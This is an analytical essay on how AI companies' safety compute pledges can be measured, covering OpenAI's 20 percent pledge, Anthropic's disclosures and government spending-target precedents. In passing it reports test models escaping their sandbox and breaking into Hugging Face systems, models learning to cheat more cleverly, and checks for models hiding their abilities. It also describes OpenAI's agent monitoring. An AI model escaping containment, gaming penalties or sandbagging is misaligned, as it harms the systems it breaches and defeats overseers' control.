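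Leike's timetable somewhat supports a late schedule. He told Filan that he wanted a good idea of the right alignment techniques after two years and a mostly finished automated alignment researcher after three, which left the fourth year for running that system at scale. But a fixed amount of compute is smallest in that fourth year, relative to the models the company is then running. The late budget would give the automated researcher 0.6 percent of the company's compute.

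If OpenAI has an average of 5.5 gigawatts over the nine months left until July 2027, it will have about 4.1 gigawatt-years to allocate. The table shows how much it would have to give if it had given nothing so far. The fixed amounts are based on its capacity at the end of 2023.

| Reading | Owed over four years (gigawatt-years) | Share of the remaining nine months' compute |
|---|---|---|
| Running share | 1.64 | 40% |
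| Fixed slice | 0.16 | 4% |
| One-year or late budget | 0.04 | 1% |

Giving up 40 percent of its compute for nine months would badly disrupt OpenAI's business, but it could supply the entire fixed slice by using all its chips for alignment for about eleven days, or the one-year budget in under three days. A larger base would raise these figures. Including the orders from the earlier example, which raised the fixed slice from 0.8 units to 2, would raise the 4 percent to 10 percent.

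So OpenAI could still meet most versions of the literal promise with a small part of what it spends, even if it started from zero now. But researchers might not be able to make good use of so many chips at once. Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so eleven days of unlimited compute would not replace four years of steady work.

If a company's compute grows, it can also fall short of a pledge early on and still meet it later without raising the share it gives to safety. The Superalignment team reportedly received 1 to 2 percent, a figure Tech Brew relays. That is far below the 20 percent that a fixed slice requires in the first year, and below the 5 percent of a one-year budget spread evenly. It matches only the first years of a budget spent late. But a company that gave a constant 2 percent of its growing compute to alignment for four years would deliver 0.8 units, the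 same total as the fixed slice. At 1 percent it would deliver 0.4 units, twice the one-year budget. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, so any later allocation would have to go to other teams' work.

The chips also need not be new. OpenAI pledged compute it had secured by July 2023, so it could argue that giving researchers those same chips in 2027, when they would be among the oldest it has, is the most literal way to fulfil the pledge.

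### What staff and the public understood

When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep roughly the same proportion as it acquired more compute, Leike said it depended on "how things go". He said the team might need much less than the promised amount, or a lot more, in which case it would have to ask for more. He was optimistic that it would get more if it had a good way to use it.

Leike seems to have understood the 20 percent as compute the team could draw on when its research was ready, rather than a quota to use up by a deadline. He summarized the commitment as "Yes, there will be compute to do this". If he was right, whether OpenAI approved reasonable requests while the team was below its 20 percent is a better test than the total delivered by July 2027. By that test, the refusals Kahn described are a clear failure, whatever the company delivers later.

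He also said OpenAI chose 20 percent because it wanted a share large enough to show it was serious, but not so large that people could question whether the company could keep the pledge and still train leading models. Both reasons depend on the pledge being a substantial sacrifice, which 20 percent of current compute is. A fixed amount that has shrunk to 0.7 percent of the company's compute by the fourth year requires little sacrifice.

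People outside the company often understood the pledge as simpler and bigger. In a July 2023 opinion piece, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira described it as "20% of its compute resources", with no cut-off date. The South China Morning Post also dropped "to date". *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary from the same month, kept the word "secured" but still called the pledge "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower". Kahn specified "then-available" computing resources, which is narrower than Leike's definition because it leaves out purchase orders.

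The popular version of the pledge comes to 8 units of compute, ten times the 0.8 units of the fixed slice. OpenAI gained goodwill from the larger figure and could have corrected it with one sentence giving the base and a yearly schedule. Because it didn't, it is partly responsible for the misunderstanding, even if the announcement was literally accurate.

Kwon's July 2024 letter loosened the terms further by replacing "four years" with multiple years. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, cites a company memo that plans for 30 gigawatts by 2030. If OpenAI were still providing a fifth of its end-2023 capacity to safety then, that would be 0.04 gigawatts, or about 0.13 percent of the planned total.

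## Which work counts as safety work

OpenAI's obligation also depends on which work it may count toward the pledge. In 2024 the company widened the pledge from superintelligence alignment to all its safety efforts, which could include anything from research on future models to filters on today's products.

Critics can raise two objections to almost any item on such a list. They can argue that the work also makes products better, so compute labelled "safety" may speed up the development of more capable models. They can also argue that the work is not additional, because the company would have done it anyway. An activity can be open to only one of these objections. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests does little for a model's abilities, but a company with a reputation to protect would probably run one without a pledge.

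### Seven contested kinds of work

Alignment research has the strongest case for counting as safety work. The main argument against counting all of it is that a model that does what people want is also easier to sell. OpenAI's planned automated alignment researcher, for example, could presumably do a good deal of capabilities research too. This overlap matters in Gan's model, where committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability.

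Training models to follow instructions is harder to classify. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, later became head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. The host Rob Wiblin, introducing a set of lectures by Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, calls the method "a key technique that made ChatGPT possible". Such training could count as safety work because companies use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, but they would also need it to sell a chatbot at all.

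Christiano also argues that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. If he is right, some of the compute spent on training out bad behavior only hides it. A reasonable compromise would be to count the development of new training methods and exclude their routine use on each new product, although both may use the same code.

Interpretability could reveal deception that does not show in a model's answers, but a developer who understands why a model fails can also use that knowledge to build a more capable one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Lewis Smith et al.) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved during 2025 from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward solving practical problems on the way to safe artificial general intelligence. The new aim is more directly about safety, which strengthens the case for counting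 the work toward a pledge. But practical tools are probably easier for product teams to borrow, and a company is more likely to pay for them without a pledge.

Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into a secure computer system, can change what a company does. In August 2026, after internal tests of an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's framework. That result was one of two reasons OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The other was an accident in which models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code.

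A test makes a model safer only if someone acts on the result, and developers also have commercial reasons to test what their models can do. The tests that best fit a safety budget are therefore those a company would not need for development or marketing, such as checks for signs that a model is hiding its abilities.

Misuse classifiers are models that screen customers' requests and a product's answers for signs of harmful use. They are one type of safeguard, a term that covers the monitoring, filtering and security measures that run alongside a model. Classifiers prevent harm now, and they use compute that the company could otherwise sell. But they run whenever customers use the product, so the compute they need rises with sales. Researchers also learn little from running them about how to control future models.

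Monitoring agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, is closer to the purpose of the 2023 pledge because it looks for misbehavior by the model and not only by its users. OpenAI's system reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, while classifiers monitor the model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator. The Next Web reports that the investigator can alert staff and that the run stops if they cannot clear the alert within 30 minutes. The argument against counting such monitoring as safety work is that it lets a company continue training and testing risky models, which makes it a running cost of capabilities research. Research into better monitors has a stronger claim to count as safety work than running them does.

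Information security matters for safety because someone who steals a model can run it without its safeguards. The AI Futures Project also expects Chinese companies to benefit from stealing American models and algorithms, which would weaken any attempt by US companies to slow down. But every technology company protects its trade secrets. Security probably relies more on staff time than on AI chips, so counting it as safety work would make little difference to a pledge of compute but could make a large difference to a pledge of dollars.

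### Can the border be measured?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to use data to separate safety from capabilities. They statistically combined many language models' scores on standard ability tests into a single capabilities score for each model, then measured how closely it correlated with the models' results on benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety.

Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including widely used tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge. A developer can therefore show "safety progress" on these benchmarks just by releasing a more capable model. Other benchmarks did not follow this pattern. More capable models tended to do worse on a test of hazardous knowledge, for example, because they knew more that could help someone cause harm. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should pursue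 goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capabilities.

This is useful evidence about additionality. If a property improves whenever models become more capable, reserving compute for it may add little. But the property may still be important, and targeted research may still improve it faster. The method is also hard to apply to a compute budget, because benchmarks score finished models, whereas a company has to classify an experiment before anyone knows what it will lead to.

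Proposals from 2026 share the worry about mislabelling but do not use correlations to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would struggle to separate the two, partly because companies know more about their own work and partly because most research is probably a mixture. In one of its projections, it assumes, without measurements to support the figure, that devoting 25 percent of compute to published safety research would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5 percent directly to capabilities research. If that ratio held at other scales, every five units of safety compute would advance capabilities as much as one unit of capabilities compute.

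The group also describes a way to avoid a yes-or-no classification. Auditors would confirm that compute went to safety research, estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its leading models, and adjust the required share accordingly. Mixed research would get partial credit, but auditors would have to estimate the value of unpublished findings, which may be no easier than classifying them.

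### Dean and Larsen's test

The most concrete definition so far comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose that AI companies publish verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular, independently audited reports of how they divide their compute, and then move compute out of capabilities research. The definition is therefore meant to support a cap on capabilities research, and measuring a safety pledge with it means using it for a different purpose.

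Under their test, compute counts as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. Research with minimal effects on capabilities counts as non-capabilities research. AI systems and people would classify the work together.

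Excluding work with "any positive effect" on capabilities is a stricter standard than allowing work with "minimal effects." Under the stricter standard, almost all alignment research would count as capabilities research, because making a model more reliable nearly always makes it more useful. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot use its non-capabilities compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities. This standard is more lenient and probably the workable one.

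Data filtering is hard to classify. Dean and Larsen list it among the central capabilities activities, and better data does make better models. But a company might also filter its training data to remove instructions for making weapons. That filtering has no obvious positive effect on capabilities, so it would count as capabilities work under the list of examples but not under the general test.

The same tool can also serve both safety and capabilities work. Dean and Larsen count evaluations and coding agents as internal inference, which they divide by whether the work significantly affects capabilities. A coding agent writing software for a safety experiment would be classified differently from the same agent preparing a training run. A test of a model's hacking skills could also change category if engineers later used its tasks as training material.

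Compute used to serve customers counts as customer service, but Dean and Larsen separate out the part whose output the company later trains on, because it contributes to capabilities. They suggest that companies make disclosures every two weeks. If a company decides months later to train on old conversations, its earlier disclosures would be wrong unless it revised them.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) set two requirements for such a definition in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, a post published the same day. First, restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies reframe their work to avoid the label. Second, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is for capabilities.

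Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all these conditions. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety and give outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss some capabilities work. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which would settle most disputes about information security.

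This preference makes sense for a cap. For a safety pledge, it produces a conservative figure that is hard to inflate, but it also gives companies a reason to favor safety projects with no practical use, because they get no credit for mixed research. Some of the most valuable safety research may well be mixed. As a fallback, Westover and Sheffield suggest ending the exemption for narrow safety activities altogether if their definition proves too hard to apply. A cap would still work under that rule, but a company's measured safety share would be zero however much safety research it did.

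Another option is to classify work by how dangerous it is. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The proposal, from the think tank Institute for Progress, would specify the risky activities in advance. This avoids having to classify every ordinary experiment, but it gives no total for safety work, so nobody could use it to check whether a company had met a 20 percent pledge.

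### One disclosure, several safety shares

Dean and Larsen illustrate their categories with a hypothetical disclosure. In it, serving customers takes 19 percent of compute, safeguard classifiers 4, capabilities research 64, non-capabilities research 4, and idle chips 7. These add up to 98 percent. The other 2 percent appears to be customer traffic that the company later trains on, since they also give a combined figure of 66 percent for capabilities.

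A second invented disclosure shows the same company after it has moved compute away from capabilities research. In the blog version of the proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026), 51 percent of compute goes to customers, 11 percent to classifiers, 19 percent to capabilities research and 11 percent to non-capabilities research, while 7 percent is idle. The table shows four ways to calculate the safety share, all counting non-capabilities research as safety research.

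| Numerator | Denominator | First disclosure | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research | All compute | 4 of 100 = 4% | 11 of 100 = 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | All research | 4 of 68 = 6% | 11 of 30 = 37% |
| Non-capabilities research and classifiers | All compute | 8 of 100 = 8% | 22 of 100 = 22% |
| Non-capabilities research and classifiers | All research and classifiers | 8 of 72 = 11% | 22 of 41 = 54% |

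The first company could report a safety share of 4, 6, 8 or 11 percent for the same use of compute, depending on the definition. All four figures are below a 20 percent target. After the reallocation, the company would miss the target if it counted only research as a share of all compute, but would meet it under the other three definitions.

Classifiers contribute much of the increase, and in this example their compute grows almost exactly in proportion to customer use. They use 4 percent of compute when customers use 19 percent, and 11 percent when customers use 51 percent, about a fifth of the customer figure in both cases. A company that counts classifiers as safety work can therefore raise its safety share of all compute by selling more of its product.

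Measuring safety work as a share of research has a different weakness, which is that the share can rise without any increase in safety research. Suppose the first company cuts capabilities research from 64 units to 16, gives the other 48 to customers, and keeps safety research at 4. The safety share of research rises from 6 percent to 20 percent. This change greatly benefits people who want slower development of powerful models, but not those who want more safety research.

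Treating non-capabilities research as safety research is questionable. Westover and Sheffield also list narrow product development as a possible non-capabilities activity, and adapting a product for a particular group of customers may do nothing for safety. So the 4 percent could include work that no one would call safety research. It could also leave out a lot of safety research, because research that also improves capabilities is counted in the 64 percent.

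This second error could be the larger one. If 10 of the 64 units were mixed research, such as interpretability work that also helps engineers improve a product, a company could argue that it spent 14 units on safety research instead of 4. That would be 14 percent of all compute, or 21 percent of research compute. By the second measure, the company could claim to have met a 20 percent pledge that it appeared to be missing by a wide margin.

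Coarser categories leave more to the company's discretion. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests as an example that companies divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers. Safeguard classifiers have no obvious place in that list. A company could count the 4 percent it spends on them as serving customers, or double its safety share by counting it as safety research.

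### OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI said its expanded monitoring used compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". The monitoring covers all inference with Astra, and all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools. The Next Web reported that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it was monitoring.

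Without that share, outsiders cannot work out how much compute goes to safety. Suppose OpenAI uses 100 units in total, including the monitoring. If 10 of them go to monitored inference, the monitoring takes 2 more, and if 50 do, it takes 10. Even if OpenAI used all its other compute for monitored inference, a 20 percent overhead would come to only a sixth of the total, or about 17 percent.

The 2023 pledge was for work on superintelligence alignment and was a share of a total fixed as of July 2023. The 2026 figure is the cost of running safeguards on current models, and it varies with how much those models are used. OpenAI introduced the monitoring after the Hugging Face breach and the Astra results. A spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it. There is no sign that OpenAI adopted the monitoring to meet the pledge.

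OpenAI could still argue that some of this compute counts, because the monitors look for models that act against their makers' intentions, which is part of what the Superalignment team set out to detect. How much of the pledge this would cover depends on the compute total the pledge is measured against. On the fixed-slice reading, OpenAI owes about 0.16 gigawatt-years over the four years. If the company has an average of 5.5 gigawatts from mid-August 2026 to July 2027 and a tenth of its compute is monitored inference, monitoring alone would use about 0.1 gigawatt-years. If a sixth of its compute is monitored inference, monitoring would cover the whole fixed slice.

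These numbers are rough, and OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm the monitored share. If they are roughly right, one classification decision could determine whether the company meets the narrower versions of its pledge, even if it does no new research on superintelligence.

### Who draws the line

At present the company decides which work counts as safety work, which is why OpenAI could broaden its pledge in 2024 without anyone else's agreement. Dean and Larsen would still have the company classify its work first, but an auditor would check the classification. The company would also publish descriptions of, for example, 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each one uses, so that readers could judge whether the label fits.

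A company has reason to classify work by its purpose, because almost anything it does to prevent harm then counts as safety work. An auditor needs rules that give the same answer whoever applies them, and would prefer categories that can be checked against records. A critic cares about what the pledge changed, and would exclude work that mainly serves the product or that the company would have done anyway. The table shows how each would probably classify the seven kinds of work, given these aims.

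| Work | Company | Auditor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Counts | Counts if the benefit to capabilities is small | Counts, apart from routine product work |
| Training models to follow instructions | Counts, especially training to refuse | Treats it as capabilities research | Excludes it, since a chatbot needs it |
| Interpretability | Counts | Checks project by project | Counts unless product teams are the main users |
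| Dangerous-capability testing | Counts | Counts if the records separate it from ordinary testing | Counts only tests beyond what a release needs |
| Misuse classifiers | Counts | Reports them on a separate line | Excludes them as a cost of serving customers |
| Monitoring of agents | Counts | Reports it on a separate line | Excludes running costs, counts research on better monitors |
| Information security | Counts, mainly in a money pledge | Ignores it in a compute pledge as too small | Excludes it as protection of trade secrets |

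The critic's version is the closest to what most people would expect from a promise of extra safety work, but it is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to judge what the company would have done without the pledge. The auditor's version avoids that judgment but may exclude good research as a result. An auditor needs instructions to choose between the versions. If the pledge says only "safety", the auditor will probably have to start from the company's own definition and check whether the company applied it consistently.

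To help outsiders trust its figure, a company could publish its list of qualifying work before the period starts and report safeguards separately from research. The company in the first invented disclosure would then report 4 percent for research and 4 percent for classifiers, and readers could decide whether to add them.

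## What companies disclose about their safety spending

Anthropic appears to be the only leading AI company that has published the share of its compute going to safety work. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute during a single week in July 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable figure. The totals used to calculate such a share are easier to find, at least for Anthropic, because the company had to publish its accounts to sell stock to the public.

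### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on October 26, contained results through June. A week later, the company added third-quarter results in an amendment. Rijo (2026) compared the two versions in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives the nine-month totals. The third-quarter compute bill in the table is the nine-month figure minus the first-half figure.

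| Billions of dollars | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| All operating expenses | 17.0 | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 8.9 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

Tom's Hardware lists Anthropic's main costs as running Claude for paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety is not listed separately. Safety research presumably falls under research and development, together with capabilities research, while misuse classifiers probably fall under the cost of serving customers. A reader could not work out the safety spending in either category from its total.

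The prospectus runs to 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and could still contain a narrower figure. But Tom's Hardware went through the compute costs in detail and reports no amount for safety. It also found that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

The accounts are more useful for the denominator, total spending, and they show how fast it can grow. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the whole first half. If a safety budget had been fixed in dollars in January, its share of compute spending would have fallen by more than half by September.

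The prospectus also lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure that Anthropic has secured but mostly not received. According to CNN Chile, $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months of the end of September, and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. If Anthropic now promised 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", as OpenAI did in 2023, that could be worth as much as $179 billion over the life of the contracts. By comparison, 20 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026 is $3.8 billion.

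Converting a safety team's share of chips into a share of dollars is difficult because the result depends on which compute price is used. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss partly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which is more expensive than long-term compute and made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. In a hypothetical case, short-term compute costs twice as much per chip-hour as long-term compute, and a safety team uses 6 percent of all chip-hours. Safety would account for 4.5 percent of the bill if accountants charged the team the long-term price, and 9 percent if they charged the short-term price on the grounds that the company had to rent extra chips to replace those the team was using. Either method would be defensible because Anthropic runs all its compute as one pool.

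These figures deserve more trust than most of what AI companies publish about themselves, since investors can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus. But the third-quarter results are unaudited, and the cover carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy. Outsiders also cannot easily get clarification for now, since Anthropic declined to comment when the Los Angeles Times asked about the filing, citing the rules that restrict what a company may say before a public offering.

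### Safety costs that no budget line would show

Part of what a company gives up for safety is the work it delays. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The delay may have lost the company substantial sales or ground to competitors, but it would not raise the measured safety share if the chips were used for other research in the meantime. If the chips stood idle, safety's share of the compute in use might rise slightly without any increase in safety research.

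In the amended prospectus, Anthropic also wrote that it may "imminently" reach the point at which AI counts as dramatically accelerating progress under its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Rijo explains that this could trigger extra safety rules. Investors therefore know that these rules may apply soon, but they have no estimate of how much compute the rules would take.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company in its filing and is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). This is one reader's interpretation, but the incentive he describes is real. A company has reason to make its safety spending look small when selling shares and large when recruiting safety researchers or talking to regulators, whereas an audited figure would be the same for every audience.

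### The estimate of 6 percent

In an analysis of how to measure the pace of AI development, published on September 17, Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of its AI research compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the estimate covered July 13 to 20. Anthropic also estimated that research and development driven by AI used about 12 percent of that compute in the same week. The two shares could overlap, because an AI system can also do safety research, so adding them could count some compute twice, and the 12 percent may not all have been capabilities work.

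The July share is a percentage of compute spending that excludes compute used to serve customers. For the first half of 2026, that spending was at least $5.93 billion, as estimated by Tom's Hardware, and at most $6.57 billion, the full compute bill minus the cost of serving paying customers. If the July share held for the whole half-year, safety work used between $356 million and $394 million of compute, or 4.0 to 4.4 percent of the full bill.

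This is very close to Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure, in which research with minimal effects on capabilities takes 6 percent of research compute and 4 percent of all compute. The match may be a coincidence, and the definitions probably differ, but it suggests that their example was realistic.

Six percent is also less than a fifth of the share that Bengio and colleagues called for in 2024, which was one-third. The comparison is rough because their proposal also covered ethical use, but only a very large difference in definitions could explain the gap.

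One week of data can't show whether the safety share is rising, because large training runs start and stop, and each one changes the total. If safety researchers use a steady 6 units while all research varies between 60 and 150, their share swings between 10 percent and 4 percent without any change in their work. A company could also choose a favorable week after seeing the data. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and a company trying to impress would probably have looked for a week with a higher share.

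How Anthropic classified its work matters at least as much. If it counted only research with no obvious commercial use, it may have left out a large amount of work that has both safety and commercial uses. If it counted safeguards or routine refusal training, the share for research on controlling future models could be well below 6 percent. The figure is still a useful precedent because it shows that a company can produce such an estimate, and Anthropic evidently did not consider it too commercially sensitive to publish.

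### What the other companies leave out

OpenAI has published its total capacity in gigawatts and the relative cost of its new monitoring, but neither figure shows how much compute goes to safety research. It has confidentially filed for its own stock market listing, which Altman said would not happen this year, according to Tom's Hardware. Outsiders would probably learn more about OpenAI's total spending from a public prospectus, but Anthropic's example gives little reason to expect a separate line for safety spending.

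The other three companies are publicly listed or part of a listed group, but this does not make their safety spending public. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Meta has been public for years, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, which went public in June, according to the Los Angeles Times. Accounting rules require listed companies to report what they spend on research and development, but not to break it down by purpose. Even the total for AI research can be hard to isolate when the same group also runs a search engine, a social network or a rocket business.

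The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers on what they disclose about their models and how they build them. The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, has experts grade companies' safety practices. These independent scorecards put pressure on companies to answer questions they would otherwise ignore, and could add one about how companies divide their compute. But a grade can't be converted into a share of spending. A company can publish an excellent risk assessment that took very little compute to prepare, and a company with a large safety budget can score badly because it doesn't publish its results.

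### Staff, papers and teams

Without spending data, outsiders often count safety researchers. Turning that count into a share of staff requires total headcount, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts at about 5,300 for Anthropic at the end of September, after growth of roughly 170 percent in a year. That implies a little under 2,000 employees a year earlier. If a hypothetical safety team had stayed at 100 people over that year, its share of staff would have fallen from about 5 percent to under 2 percent.

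Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers, or 2.8 percent of its 5,300 employees, toward safety-related work in 2026. This is a substantial transfer, because a fast-growing business would rather keep its product engineers where they are. To measure the effect on safety spending, an outsider would also need to know how long the engineers stayed and how much compute they received in their new jobs.

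Staff numbers are a poor guide to how much compute a team uses. Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 works out to about $3.5 million per employee, so a researcher's chips can easily cost more than employing the researcher. Former members of OpenAI's Superalignment team complained about a shortage of chips rather than staff. Headcount is also becoming a weaker guide to how much work a team does. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express. A small team with many AI agents may now use more compute and finish more experiments than a large team without them.

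The share of a company's published papers that are about safety will usually overstate the share of its research devoted to safety, because companies keep their best capabilities research secret and have less reason to hide safety research. If a company writes 40 safety papers and 60 capabilities papers and publishes them all, safety makes up 40 percent of its publications. If it withholds 50 of the capabilities papers, that figure rises to 80 percent, although its researchers have done the same work. A short essay also counts the same as an experiment run on thousands of chips. Paper counts are therefore better evidence that a company does some safety research than of how much it does.

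It is easy to see when a company opens or closes a team, but hard to interpret the change. When OpenAI closed its preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophic harm, it may have been cutting the work or spreading it among other groups. The same is true of the end of its Superalignment team. Compute records from before and after each closure would show which happened.

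Altman's 2026 remark that much compute had moved to safety is more relevant because it concerns chips. But "much" could mean a large number of chips that are still a small share of the total. He could also have been counting the new monitoring as safety. The table shows whether each of the main statements from 2026 gives a number and something to compare it with.

| Statement | Number | Base | Main uncertainty |
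|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate of safety compute | About 6 percent | Research and development compute, July 13 to 20 | Definition of safety; other weeks |
| OpenAI's monitoring overhead | About 20 percent | Inference compute being monitored | Size of the base |
| Anthropic's move of product engineers | About 150 people | None in the number itself; about 5,300 employees from the prospectus | Duration; compute per person |
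| Altman's remark on compute | None | None | Both the amount and the kind of work |
| Closure of OpenAI's preparedness team | None | None | Whether the work continued elsewhere |

Only the first row comes close to what someone checking a share pledge needs.

### Pledges of shares and fixed sums

Companies have been more precise about money and equity they give away. Anthropic's pledge of 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund also appears in its prospectus, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The shares would be worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation from the company's last private funding round, in May 2026, and $100 billion at the $2 trillion listing valuation forecast in some press reports. Even the lower figure would pay for all of Anthropic's compute for more than a year at its third-quarter rate of spending.

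Shares are easy to count because a company has to keep a record of who owns them. Once Anthropic has issued the shares and the fund holds them, an outsider can calculate the proportion from the share counts and value the shares at their stock exchange price. Nobody has to judge whether a particular share counts as safety spending. The recipient is also outside the company's ordinary budget process, unlike an internal safety team, and will notice if the shares do not arrive.

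The percentage doesn't specify how much of the money will go to AI safety. "Public benefit" could also mean medical research or help for people who lose their jobs, and the fund could hold its shares for years before spending anything. The fund also becomes richer when Anthropic's value rises, which could make its managers reluctant to support work that would slow the company down. The equity also doesn't entitle Anthropic's own safety researchers to use any of its chips. At the end of September, the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments but was still paying a premium for extra compute, so it can probably give up wealth more easily than computing capacity.

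In its third-quarter accounts, Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for its donation-matching programme, a figure it had to calculate because the charges affected its reported loss. The accounts do not state how much it spent on safety compute, which readers have to estimate from a single week. If safety work took 6 percent of research compute in that quarter, and research took the same two-thirds of all compute as in the first half, the safety compute cost about $390 million, around a fifth of the charge for donations.

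A fixed annual sum is simpler still. Nvidia has committed $50 million a year of compute to research in the United Kingdom, and the recipients can confirm each year whether they received it. At the H100 rental rates that Runpod listed, that sum would rent roughly 1,000 to 1,800 chips for a full year.

Because Nvidia makes the chips, compute worth $50 million at rental prices may cost it much less to provide, so the pledge would be clearer if it also named a number of chip-hours. How much of the compute serves safety depends on which research projects receive it. A thousand chips would be a very large resource for a university group. Anthropic spent an average of $107 million a day on compute in the third quarter, and at that rate it would use up Nvidia's annual contribution in about eleven hours.

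## Spending shares that governments promised: aid, defence and health

Governments have been making pledges to spend a fixed share of income or budget for more than fifty years, and unlike most AI companies, they publish figures that outsiders can check. Three pledges have long records: 0.7 percent of national income for foreign aid, 2 percent of economic output for defence, and 15 percent of African government budgets for health. Each began as a voluntary promise, without the refunds, penalties or statutory set-asides that back some other fixed-share spending rules. In the latest counts, 4 of 34 donors met the aid target, every NATO member reported meeting the defence target, and 2 of 55 African countries met the health target.

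### The aid target

The aid target grew out of a 1958 suggestion by the World Council of Churches that 1 percent of rich countries' national income should go to poor ones. Governments could not have met that target on their own because it included private investment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out in its history of the target that governments can neither control nor predict such investment. Later proposals covered only public money. In 1969 a commission led by Lester Pearson, a former prime minister of Canada, proposed 0.7 percent by 1975, or by 1980 at the latest. The UN General Assembly took up the idea in its *International Development Strategy for the Second United Nations Development Decade* (1970).

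The target of 0.7 percent for public aid has weak foundations. In the early 1960s, economists estimated how much investment poor countries needed to grow at about 5 percent a year, then subtracted what those countries could save themselves. The gap was around $10 billion, which happened to be about 1 percent of rich countries' income. According to Clemens and Moss (2005), in *Ghost of 0.7%*, the move from that figure to 0.7 percent was an arbitrary compromise over what seemed politically feasible. When they applied essentially the same method to 2005 conditions, they got 0.01 percent for the poorest countries. They presented this result as a reason to distrust the method, not as a recommendation. By Leike's account, OpenAI's 20 percent also came partly from a judgment about what was feasible, so a precise percentage does not necessarily reflect a precise estimate of need.

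Clemens and Moss also found that, before 2005, no government had agreed in a UN forum to reach 0.7 percent, although many had promised to move toward it. The United States said in 1970 that it did not subscribe to specific targets or timetables, and Switzerland, which was not yet a UN member, never adopted the figure. It would be unfair to say that either broke a promise. A low compliance rate for the UN target therefore partly reflects weak commitments.

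The UK and the other European members of the G8, a group of large economies, made a firmer promise at the 2005 Gleneagles summit, pledging to reach 0.7 percent by 2015. The UK reached the target in 2013, according to *Management of the official development assistance spending target*, a briefing from the UK's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI). France and Italy did not keep the commitment, and Germany has reached 0.7 percent only in some years. Of the four, only the UK met the target for several years running, and its spending has since dropped well below that level.

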